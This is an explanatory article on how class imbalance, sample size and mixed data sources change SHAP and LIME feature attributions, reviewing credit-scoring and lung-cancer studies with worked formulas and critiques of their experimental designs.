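# How class imbalance and mixed data sources change feature attributions

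## What feature attributions measure, and why data can change them

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each input feature, such as income, age or smoking history, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The number is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Lenders, hospitals and regulators are interested in these numbers because many current models, such as ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, have no short list of coefficients that a person could read.

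Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.40, while its average prediction over past applicants is 0.10. An attribution divides the difference of 0.30 among her features. It might assign 0.17 to the size of the loan and 0.13 to her low savings. Now the bank retrains the model on data with fewer defaults, or pools its records with those of another lender, and runs the explanation again. The attributions for the same application may well differ. The model may now work differently, the explanation may be comparing her with different people, or the method may be noisy. The bank can't tell which from the attributions alone.

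### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their numbers

Two methods dominate the experiments on this question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a payout among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. For a model $f$, a case $x$ and $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

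$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is any set of features that excludes $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The last bracket is the change in $v$ from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front weights the sets so that $\phi_i$ equals the feature's average effect over all possible orders of adding the features.

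Most models cannot handle a case with blanks, so SHAP has to put something in place of the unknown features. It takes the values from reference data, a sample of other cases, which the literature also calls background data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\, f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})$$

$Z$ is a random case from the reference data, $x_S$ contains the applicant's values on the features in $S$, $Z_{\bar S}$ contains the random case's values on the remaining features, and $\mathbb{E}_Z$ is the average over such cases. When no features are known, $v$ is the model's mean prediction over the reference data. This mean is the base value, and adding all the attributions to it gives $f(x)$.

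In the loan example, the base value is 0.10. Suppose the average prediction is 0.20 given only her loan size, 0.16 given only her savings, and 0.40 given both. Loan size then adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, so its attribution is the mean, 0.17. Savings add 0.06 if they come first and 0.20 if they come second, so their attribution is 0.13.

The name SHAP covers several quantities. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ with a conditional average, so if the loan is large, the incomes filled in are those of people who take out large loans. The formula above is their shortcut, which treats features as independent and fills in incomes from people with loans of any size. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also describes a version that replaces the reference sample with a single baseline case. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022),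 Chen, Covert and colleagues count 24 algorithms and sort them by how they remove features and how they estimate the Shapley values.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had earlier proposed LIME. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that lie close to the original:

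$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of the original, and $z'$ is the same copy written as ones and zeros that record which parts of the original it keeps. $G$ is the family of simple models, and $g$ is one of them. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls with the distance $D$ between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. $\xi(x)$ is the $g$ with the smallest total, and its coefficients are the attributions. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different attributions.

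### Rare outcomes and mixed sources

A dataset has class imbalance when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The rarer outcome is the minority class, and its share of all cases is the prevalence. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) uses four public credit datasets, in which between 6.74% and 30% of borrowers default. Diseases can be far rarer. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (Rai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses British primary care records from roughly 1.4 million patients, of whom 8,412 have lung cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%.

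Having few minority cases is a different problem from having a low share of them. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, writes that 20 events in 1,000 records are a problem, while 2,000 events in 100,000 records, the same 2%, are plenty. A formula from King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explains why. The precision of the coefficients in a logistic regression depends on a sum over all records of $p(1-p)$ times the squares and products of the features, where $p$ is a record's predicted probability. When events are rare, $1-p$ is close to 1, so each record contributes a weight of about $p$, and these weights add up to about the number of events. If the events are loan defaults, another million people who repaid would add almost no precision. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves the matching result for very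 large samples and adds that one can sometimes discard most of the common class without losing precision.

Experiments on imbalance tend to change the minority class's share of the data and its number of cases together. Rai and colleagues train on sets of 13,460 records each, so as the prevalence of lung cancer falls from 50% to 0.6%, the number of cancer cases falls from 6,730 to 82. If the attributions change, the cause may be the rarity of the disease or the model having only 82 cancer cases to learn from. Ballegeer and colleagues also keep the sample size constant while they lower the default rate, so their design has the same ambiguity.

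Dataset heterogeneity means that the sources of a dataset, or several datasets for the same task, differ in population, measurement or labelling. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares every liver cancer patient at the local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients not only have the disease but also sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. A model can do well on this mixture by recognising people who see doctors. An accurate attribution would then put weight on signs of seeing doctors, and a reader could mistake these for signs of liver cancer because of how the data were collected, even though the explanation method worked correctly.

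### Three sources of change

Attributions can change because the model changed, as they should. Retraining on new data produces a new $f$, and retraining on the same data with a new random seed may too. When there are few minority cases, the coefficients vary more from one sample to the next. Correlated features add to this variation because models with nearly equal accuracy can divide the weight among them differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) demonstrates this on synthetic data.

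**Different reference data.** A linear model shows this most plainly. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_j x_j$, with weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$. Under the independence shortcut, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(x_j-\mathbb{E}(x_j)\bigr)$$

that is, the weight times the applicant's distance from the reference mean. (They give the base value as $b$, which is right only if the weighted means cancel out; in general it is $b+\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}(x_j)$.)

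Suppose each percentage point of debt relative to income adds 0.05 to a risk score, and an applicant's debts are 40% of her income. The average is 30% among borrowers who repaid and 45% among those who defaulted. A reference sample with 6% defaulters has a mean of 30.9%, so the feature's attribution is 0.05 × (40 − 30.9) = +0.455. If the model, applicant and score stay the same but the reference sample is balanced, the mean rises to 37.5% and the attribution drops to +0.125. If the sample contains only defaulters, the attribution is −0.25, and her debts appear to lower her risk.

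The base value also depends on the data. *ShapShift* (2026), which aims to explain changes in a model's average output, notes that a fixed model's mean prediction typically changes when the population does. Attributions must add up to the prediction minus the base value, so changing the base value changes their total. This is why Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the reference data as part of the definition of a SHAP value. SHAP values computed with two reference populations compare the applicant with different groups, so they can differ and both be correct.

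SHAP attributions can change between runs because the software samples at random. With $d$ features, an exact SHAP value for each feature needs $2^{d-1}$ feature sets, so general-purpose software samples some of the sets, and usually a small part of the reference data too. Hwang and colleagues give an example from German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 borrowers, in which a model refuses a loan to an applicant they call Alice. In one SHAP run, the top three features are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, with the same model and input, they are her savings, checking account and credit history.

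This noise is easy to confuse with the effect of changing the reference data, because both involve different reference rows. Two random samples of 100 rows from one population give noisy estimates of the same number, and the estimates get closer as the samples grow. If the samples come from different populations, they estimate different numbers, so a difference remains however large the samples are.

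Hwang and colleagues compared how much disagreement came from retraining the model and how much came from rerunning the explainer. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while rerunning the explainer did on two datasets of about 45,000 records. They could not fully control which feature sets the software sampled, so the explainer's share includes more than the effect of choosing different reference rows. The results still suggest that neither cause can be assumed negligible.

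### What a change of prevalence does by itself

How much should an attribution move if the minority class becomes rarer and nothing else changes? For a model that has learned the true probabilities there is an exact answer. Write $P(x\mid 1)$ for the distribution of features among minority cases, $P(x\mid 0)$ for the distribution among the rest, and $\tau$ for the prevalence. Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 0)} + \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

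The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. On the right, only the first term depends on the features. Prevalence affects only the second term, which is the same for everybody.

In a logistic model, the log-odds are an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, so a change in prevalence changes the intercept but not the slopes. King and Zeng give the correction for a model trained on a sample whose share of events differs from the population's. For a model trained on a balanced sample and applied to a population with a prevalence of 0.6%, the correction subtracts ln(0.994/0.006), or about 5.11, from the intercept.

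A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in both models. In the balanced model, it raises a person's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. In the model for the real population, it raises the same person's probability from 0.006 to about 0.016, a gain of 0.010. The same multiplication of the odds therefore produces an attribution about 23 times smaller on the probability scale.

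LIME's coefficients also shrink if it explains probabilities. In a very narrow neighbourhood, a coefficient approaches the slope of the probability curve, which is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and about 42 times smaller at a probability of 0.006 than at 0.50. Rai and colleagues explain the change in their attributions in a related way. They say that imbalanced training data shrinks the predictions for the minority class, and the SHAP values shrink with them. This explanation is correct on the probability scale, but it doesn't show that the model now relies on different features.

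A change in the intercept can also change how features rank on the probability scale, because their attributions may not all shrink by the same factor. Suppose two models differ only in their intercept, and a person differs from a single reference case in three features that change the log-odds by −3, −1.2 and +1. If the reference case has a probability of 0.50, the SHAP values on the probability scale are −0.426, −0.168 and +0.134. If it has a probability of 0.006, they are −0.0063, −0.0035 and +0.0040, which reverses the order of the second and third features by size. This happens because the probability curve bends upwards at low probabilities, so an increase in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal decrease does. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values are −3, −1.2 and +1 in both models. A difference between models in the ranking of probability attributions can therefore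 come entirely from the intercept.

All of this assumes that the feature distributions within each class stay fixed. Randomly discarding majority cases keeps them fixed, but adding a second hospital with sicker patients changes them, as does SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling that creates synthetic minority cases by interpolating between real ones. The slopes also stay the same only if the model has the right form and enough data. For example, a depth-limited tree ensemble may well split differently when the class shares change.

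Rebalancing the training data sometimes hardly changes how a model ranks its features. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares two gradient-boosted tree models on a German credit dataset, one trained with SMOTE and one without. Their rankings of features by average absolute SHAP value are nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean the same order), although SMOTE distorts the predicted probabilities. This is only one dataset, and its imbalance is mild, with about 30% of borrowers classed as bad risks. Averaging over many cases can also hide reversals in individual ones.

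### Stable, consistent, faithful

Researchers who ask whether imbalance makes explanations "worse" measure at least four different things.

| Property | What varies | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Stability across retraining | The training sample | Attributions for the same case from many retrained models |
| Agreement with a balanced model | The class shares in the training data | Attributions from an imbalanced model and from one with equal class shares |
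| Stability under small input changes | The case, slightly | Attributions for near-identical cases under one model |
| Faithfulness | The method or its settings | The attribution and what the model actually computes |

Papers use "stability" and "consistency" to mean different things. Ballegeer and colleagues use "stability" for how attributions behave across retrained models, and call an explanation "robust" if similar inputs get similar attributions. Rai and colleagues call that second property "stability" and use "consistency" for agreement with a balanced model. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a mathematical axiom unrelated to either.

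Agreement with a balanced model is the hardest of the four to interpret. Rai and colleagues chose a balanced model for comparison because most studies balance their data before training. That is a sensible choice, but the balanced model isn't necessarily right. In the log-odds example, a perfect model of the real population would disagree with it.

Faithfulness is closest to what a loan applicant presumably wants, but it is difficult to measure. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. However, the usual ways of probing a model can themselves change its predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes medical images in which masking unimportant regions pushes the model towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. The attribution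 then partly measures how the model responds to masks.

Attributions can be stable and still give the applicant no useful information, for example if they are the same for everyone. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random reference rows with K-Means summaries, a small set of cluster centres that stand in for the full data. The attributions then barely varied between runs. But for a decision tree on a large credit dataset, 89% of the comparisons with the full reference data exceeded the study's threshold for disagreement about the top three features, against 6% for random samples. The summaries define a slightly different reference population, so the attributions were stable but measured each feature's contribution relative to that population instead of the full data.

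Attributions should change when the model changes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. Using LIME, they found that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and were more common in one group. If someone strips out the headers and retrains the model, the old attributions no longer describe it. A method that kept returning them would score well on stability but would not show that the problem had been fixed.

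## Credit scoring: retraining models with fewer and fewer defaults

The first tests of whether class imbalance makes attributions less stable came from credit scoring. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) knew of no earlier work on the question when they wrote *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*. They used UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 to build datasets with progressively rarer defaults. SHAP and LIME attributions both became less stable as the imbalance grew, and two open credit datasets gave similar results.

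According to Ballegeer and colleagues, who adapted the method for a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues used random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and explained 200 loans in each of five repetitions. They used four measures of stability. Two came from research on the randomness in LIME's own sampling, so a worse score on those can mean that the explainer became noisier while the model stayed the same. Ballegeer and colleagues kept only the coefficient of variation, which tracks the sizes of attributions, and sequential rank agreement, which tracks their order.

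They also asked whether explanations become more or less stable when a bank trains its model to lose as little money as possible rather than to predict default as well as possible.

### Models that count money

An ordinary credit model treats every missed default as equally bad. A cost-sensitive model weights each mistake by what it would cost. In the cost scheme that Ballegeer and colleagues use, a missed default on a loan of size $A$ costs $0.75A$, because they assume that the lender recovers a quarter. Refusing a good borrower costs the lost revenue $r$ plus $C$, the expected loss, net of profit, on the average customer who would get the money instead. If an applicant's true probability of default is $p$ and the model gives her a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the expected cost is

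$$p\,(1-s)\,0.75A+(1-p)\,s\,(r+C)$$

Three of the four cost-sensitive models (variants of XGBoost, logistic regression and a neural network) directly minimise the average of this cost. The fourth, a random forest, uses costs to determine where its trees split.

Averaged over four datasets, cost-sensitive XGBoost cuts the expected cost by 55% compared with giving every applicant the average default rate, while ordinary XGBoost cuts it by 29%. But the cost-sensitive model's scores are poor probability estimates. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.202, which is worse than both ordinary XGBoost (0.102) and giving every applicant the average default rate (0.143).

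This probably follows from the formula, in which the expected cost for a given applicant is linear in $s$ and therefore lowest at 0 or 1. Suppose a missed default would cost 7,500 and a wrongful refusal 1,500. The two expected costs are equal at a default probability of 1,500/9,000, or about 0.17, so an ideal cost-sensitive model would give a score of 0 to an applicant at 0.16 and a score of 1 to an applicant at 0.18. Real models only approximate this step, but their scores tend towards 0 or 1. This matters when the models are retrained, because a small change in what a model has learned can move an applicant across the step.

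### The experiment

Ballegeer and colleagues used four public datasets: Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), VUB Credit Scoring (VUB), Home Equity (HMEQ) and South German Credit (SGCS). They set aside 300 test loans from each, keeping the original share of defaults. They then resampled the remaining loans into training sets with default rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, drawing 25 sets at each rate. They trained four ordinary and four cost-sensitive models on each set and explained the same 300 loans with SHAP and LIME. This produced 1,600 models per dataset, not counting those trained for tuning.

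The experiment measures how much the attributions for a single loan differ among the 25 models at a given default rate. It doesn't compare the attributions at 1% with those at 30%.

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of a feature's importance over the 25 runs, divided by its mean. Ballegeer and colleagues average this over the $P$ features to get one number for each loan $i$:

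$$\mathrm{CoV}_i=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\sigma_{ip}}{\mu_{ip}}$$

Dividing by the mean is useful here, because if rarer defaults shrink all the attributions by the same factor, the CoV does not change.

Sequential rank agreement (SRA) uses only the order of the features. Despite the name, a higher value means more disagreement. For each feature that ranks in the top $d$ in at least one run, SRA computes the variance of its rank across runs, then averages these variances. Ballegeer and colleagues illustrate it with five features and three runs. The CoV column below is calculated from their numbers using the sample standard deviation.

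| Feature | Importance in three runs | CoV | Rank in three runs | Variance of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.21, 0.36 | 0.35 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.84, 0.22, 0.28 | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.55, 0.33, 0.89 | 0.48 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.93, 0.65, 0.77 | 0.18 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.12, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.09 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

The average CoV is 0.37. For the SRA at depth 1, only C and D ever take first place, so it is the mean of 1 and 0.33, or 0.67. At depth 2, B joins them and the SRA rises to 0.78. At depth 3, A joins too and it falls back to 0.67. With all five features it is 0.53, because E never moves. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of features twice, which would give 0.33 at depth 1. The worked example there and the one in the slides that Ballegeer and colleagues presented in August 2025 both divide once.)

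The CoV gives every feature the same weight, so a feature that hardly affects the prediction can raise the average as much as the most important one. Ballegeer and colleagues rank features by absolute value, so the ranking can't detect a change of sign, and neither can their CoV if it also uses absolute values. A feature that raises an applicant's risk by 0.2 in one run and lowers it by 0.2 in the next would then look perfectly stable, although the applicant would receive opposite explanations.

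The SRA depends on the number of features. If the ranks were random, each feature's rank would have an expected variance of $(P^2-1)/12$, which is 8.25 for 10 features and 33.25 for 20, so Ballegeer and colleagues warn against comparing SRA values between datasets. They use a depth of 10 to leave out unimportant features, but this excludes nothing in GMSC, which has only 10 features.

These two measures are becoming common in the field. Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck also use them in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, and conclude that good predictive performance is not enough to make a credit model reliable.

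### Less stable below 5% defaults

For all four datasets, the CoV of SHAP attributions rises as defaults become rarer, with most of the rise at default rates below 5%. LIME attributions follow a similar pattern, with generally lower CoV values. Ballegeer and colleagues report that the pattern holds for all four types of model, which extends the earlier result for random forests and XGBoost to logistic regression and neural networks.

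Cost-sensitive models are less stable than ordinary ones at every default rate, and the gap widens as defaults get rarer. For the CoV of SHAP, the difference is statistically significant at every rate on every dataset (p < 0.001). Those p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the test compares distributions over 300 loans whose values all come from models trained on the same 25 training sets. An unusual batch of training sets would shift the values for many loans together. Still, a gap that appears at eight default rates in four datasets is unlikely to be due to chance.

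There are exceptions. On GMSC, whose original default rate is 6.74%, the CoV also rises when the resampled rate reaches 25% or more, for both SHAP and LIME. On VUB and SGCS, the SRA of SHAP doesn't rise steadily as defaults get rarer. For the cost-sensitive models, LIME's rankings are clearly less stable at every rate on every dataset except SGCS.

VUB and SGCS are also the two datasets with 20 features, so some of the irregularity could come from the SRA itself. When a dataset has more features, more of them can enter the top 10 in only one of the 25 runs, and each one that does changes the set over which the SRA averages. In the worked example, the SRA rose and then fell as this set grew.

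Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that cost-sensitive models are worse because they mix up how a feature relates to default with how it relates to the cost of default, which makes the learned relationships noisier. A more specific mechanism that fits their setup is the step described above. If two retrained models put an applicant's risk at 0.16 and 0.18, an ordinary model's attributions hardly change, while an ideal cost-sensitive score jumps from 0 to 1, and the attributions have to account for the whole jump.

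The other is that a few large loans can dominate the training. On VUB, HMEQ and SGCS, a few defaults cost far more than the rest. If a training set has seven defaults and one of them costs ten times as much as each of the others, that loan accounts for 10/16 of the total cost of default, or 63%. The next training set may not include it. This would explain why the gap widens when defaults are few.

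The cost-sensitive random forest would be a good test of the step explanation, because it doesn't minimise the expected cost directly and its Brier score (0.117) is almost the same as the ordinary forest's (0.115). If the step is the main cause, the two forests should be about equally stable. The main plots average over all four cost-sensitive models, so they don't show this forest's stability separately.

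In their slides, Ballegeer and colleagues conclude that cost-sensitive models in their current form will fail to meet regulatory standards for explanation. Their experiment shows that these models' explanations are less stable than those of other models, but it can't support that conclusion because it has no threshold for how much instability a regulator would accept.

### Rare, few, or different each time

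The more basic problem is that a training set of constant size contains fewer defaults as the default rate falls. Ballegeer and colleagues set the size to the number of available defaults divided by 0.3, which they say removes the influence of sample size. The last three columns below are not published figures. They are calculated from the dataset sizes and this rule, assuming that the rule counts only the defaults left after the test loans are set aside.

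| Dataset | Loans | Features | Original default rate | Defaults per training set at 30% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMSC | 112,915 | 10 | 6.74% | 7,590 | 1,265 | 253 |
| VUB | 18,667 | 20 | 16.95% | 3,113 | 519 | 104 |
| HMEQ | 5,960 | 12 | 19.95% | 1,129 | 188 | 38 |
| SGCS | 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 210 | 35 | 7 |

At a default rate of 1%, the models for SGCS have seven defaults from which to learn about 20 features. With so few defaults, their explanations are unlikely to be stable, and instability would be little evidence about the effect of imbalance itself.

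The overlap in defaults between training sets also changes with the default rate and the number of defaults. If the resampling draws defaults without replacement, each of the 25 training sets at 30% contains all the available defaults. At 1%, each set contains a thirtieth of them, so two sets for GMSC would have about 8 of their 253 defaults in common, and two sets for SGCS would usually have none. Models trained on the same defaults will tend to agree, whether or not defaults are rare.

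How much of the result could this produce? Take something simpler than an attribution, such as the average income of the defaulters in a training set. Sampling theory gives its standard deviation across resamples. If $\tau$ is the default rate, it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30}{\tau}-1}$$

As a multiple of its value at 15%, the result is 0 at 30%, 0.4 at 25%, 1.4 at 10%, 2.2 at 5%, 3.0 at 3% and 5.4 at 1%. The curve is fairly flat down to 5% and then climbs steeply, much as Ballegeer and colleagues found for the CoV. In this calculation, the rise comes only from the training sets containing fewer defaults and sharing fewer of them, not from rarity itself. The match is only rough, because attributions are more complicated than an average income and also vary with the other loans in the sample, the random seed and the explainer's noise. But a pattern like the published one would appear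 even if rarity itself had no effect.

SGCS is the extreme case, with 210 defaults and 490 other loans left after removing the test loans. A training set with a 30% default rate needs exactly that many of each. So if no loan appears twice, all 25 training sets at that rate are identical, and any remaining instability comes from random seeds and the explainers. At every lower rate, each set needs more than the 490 available non-defaults, up to 693 at 1%, so the resampling must have repeated some of them.

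The models' settings also change with the default rate. Ballegeer and colleagues tune them on the first training set at each rate and reuse them for the other 24. With seven defaults, each fold of the five-fold cross-validation has only one or two, so the choice of settings is mostly chance, and a poor choice affects all 25 models at that rate. This could make the results jump from one rate to the next, and could be part of the reason why GMSC becomes less stable at 25% and above. A shortage of defaults can't be the reason, since their number is highest there.

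They also refit the SHAP and LIME explainers on each training set, so the reference data change whenever the model does. How much instability this adds to the SHAP values depends on how many reference rows SHAP uses. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured the variance of SHAP values for hospital patients at different reference sample sizes. For age, the total variance fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. If the credit experiment used small reference samples, some of its instability would come from the samples rather than the models.

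These doubts may extend to the mortgage study, because Ballegeer and colleagues say they took their controlled resampling from Chen and colleagues. If the mortgage training sets were also all the same size, the number of defaults fell along with their share of the data, and the same doubt applies. The only way to avoid it would be to make defaults rarer by adding non-defaults to a fixed set of defaults.

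The instability could still be real. A bank that retrains its model on a new year's loans gets mostly new defaults, so the low overlap at 1% is closer to practice than the complete overlap at 30%. The experiment probably makes the explanations at 30% look more stable than a bank would find them.

### Does the number of cases matter by itself?

Some studies changed the amount of data while keeping the class shares roughly constant. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained models on five public datasets, using 16 records, then 32, 64 and so on. For each dataset they used the three best of 17 model types. At each size they retrained the models in ten-fold cross-validation and compared the SHAP values. Any two training sets in that scheme share eight ninths of their records, whatever the size.

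Explanations from fewer than 128 records varied widely. For a single type of model retrained on different folds, the rank correlation between sample size and how closely the explanations agreed was 0.89 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. It was 0.46 on a diabetes dataset and 0.41 on the Framingham heart study, but neither correlation was significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple tests. On German Credit, which like SGCS has 1,000 loans and 20 features, it was 0.08. The German Credit models predicted hardly better than chance, so they may have learned few consistent patterns to explain.

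Agreement between different types of model rose more clearly with sample size, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.88 on COMPAS, the diabetes data and Framingham. However, Poiret and colleagues measured agreement against the average explanation at the largest sample size. Models trained on nearly that much data helped to define the average, so they were more likely to match it.

They also noticed that models trained on very few records sometimes agreed well despite predicting badly. As the data grew, agreement fell and then rose again. A model that has learned almost nothing may give everyone much the same explanation each time, which is another possible reason for the uneven results on SGCS at low default rates.

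In medicine, *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance* (Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of minority cases. The researchers predicted which Finnish patients with type 2 diabetes would have poor control of their blood sugar. Their training sets had between 41 and 447 poorly controlled patients, always about 7% of the total, and the model settings stayed the same. They report that SHAP values became more stable with more data, and that the top feature was more stable than the rest.

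Their text gives only one set of variances, for a feature recording other heart disease. They list the variances "from 100% to 10%" of the data as 0.0028, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0001. In that order, the full dataset gives the least stable values, which contradicts their conclusion, but they may have listed the sizes in reverse. They also used the training data as the reference data, so even results that fit their conclusion would not show whether the model or the reference sample caused the differences in variance.

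*Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) examines whether SHAP and a second explanation method agree more when there is more data. Agreement tended to increase between 1,000 and 32,000 records, but the results were so scattered that the paper does not consider the link established. Two methods can also disagree for reasons that more data would not remove.

Resampling can change the minority class's share without adding real cases. One such method, SMOTE, hardly changed the SHAP ranking in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Dube and Verster (2024), in *Interpretability of the random forest model under class imbalance*, duplicated 1,059 fraud records at random until there were 16,357, which raised fraud from 1% to 15% of the dataset. They found that feature importance varied with the class shares. Neither study measured how much attributions vary between models retrained at the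 same share, so neither can show whether rarity causes instability.

Taken together, this is moderate evidence that having few cases makes explanations less stable, and hardly any evidence about rarity alone.

### Separating the three

GMSC is large enough for an experiment that would distinguish them. Excluding 300 test loans, it has about 7,590 defaults and 105,000 other loans.

A test of rarity would put 40 defaults in every training set and change only the number of other loans, from 93 (a 30% default rate) to 3,960 (a 1% rate). Twenty-five training sets with no loans in common would need at most 1,000 defaults and 99,000 other loans, and GMSC has enough of both. A test of the number of defaults would keep the rate at 30% and compare sets containing 40 defaults with sets containing 300, again with no loans in common. A test of overlap would keep 300 defaults and 700 other loans in each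 set but draw all the sets from a pool of 400 defaults and 933 other loans, so that any two sets share about three quarters of their loans.

A simpler way to control the overlap is the bootstrap, which draws loans with replacement. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) retrains each model on 100 bootstrap samples to see how much the attributions vary. If each sample is as large as the training set, about 63% of the distinct loans in one sample also appear in another, whatever the default rate. But the bootstrap does not control the number of defaults in each sample.

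The model settings and the reference data would have to stay the same throughout. The credit results also don't show how much of the variation is the explainer's own noise. To measure that, the experiment would need to run the explainer several times on one unchanged model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) includes such a check in a study of grouping numerical features into bins. For LIME, rerunning the explainer changed the ranking of features more than the binning did.

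For logistic regression, King and Zeng's result on precision suggests that rarity alone would not make explanations less stable. The variance of an estimated difference between two groups is roughly proportional to $1/n_1+1/n_0$, where $n_1$ is the number of defaults and $n_0$ the number of other loans. With 40 defaults, going from 93 other loans to 3,960 lowers the standard deviation by about 16%. The explanations should therefore be slightly more stable, at least on the log-odds scale, even though defaults would be thirty times rarer. Tree ensembles could behave differently.

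What a bank should do depends on the cause of the instability. If the low proportion of defaults makes explanations unstable, discarding some of the good loans before training could help. If the cause is too small a number of defaults, discarding good loans would only lose information, and the bank would need data on more defaults, for example from earlier years of lending.

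## Lung cancer risk: comparing imbalanced models with a balanced one

Rai and colleagues compared lung cancer models trained at different prevalences, whereas the larger credit experiment compared models trained at the same default rate. They used a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without cancer as the reference, and measured how much other models' explanations differed from that model's as cancer became rarer in the training data.

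### The experiment

The models predict a diagnosis of lung cancer from 27 features, including age, smoking, past illnesses, family history and symptoms such as breathlessness. Rai and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, which left 6,730 with lung cancer and 1,112,055 without. They drew eight training sets of 13,460 patients each from this group. The last column below is calculated from their counts, using the fact that the balanced set includes every available cancer patient.

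| Share with cancer | Cancer patients | Other patients | Share of the balanced set's cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,730 | 6,730 | 100% |
| 40% | 5,384 | 8,076 | 80% |
| 30% | 4,038 | 9,422 | 60% |
| 20% | 2,692 | 10,768 | 40% |
| 10% | 1,346 | 12,114 | 20% |
| 5% | 673 | 12,787 | 10% |
| 1% | 135 | 13,325 | 2% |
| 0.6% (original) | 82 | 13,378 | 1.2% |

They trained XGBoost, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) on each set. They limited the trees to a depth of five and left all other settings at their defaults. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain each model's predictions for the same 100 random test patients. For each patient, they compared the model's ten most important features with those of the balanced model of the same type.

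### Two measures of agreement

The Jaccard index measures whether two lists contain the same features. If $A$ and $B$ are the two top-ten lists, it is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Rank agreement has the same denominator, but counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists:

$$R=\frac{|\{s\in A\cap B:\ \mathrm{rank}_A(s)=\mathrm{rank}_B(s)\}|}{|A\cup B|}$$

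In the paper's example, the lists are a, b, c, d, e and a, f, g, d, e. Three features keep their positions and the lists contain seven distinct features, so the rank agreement is 3/7. Rai and colleagues adapted the measure from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022). *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* divides by the length of the list instead, which would give 3/5.

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. When asked what makes two explanations disagree, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned a feature that raises the prediction in one explanation and lowers it in the other, and 18 mentioned a different order of features. The lung cancer study tests for different features and a different order, but neither of its measures considers whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

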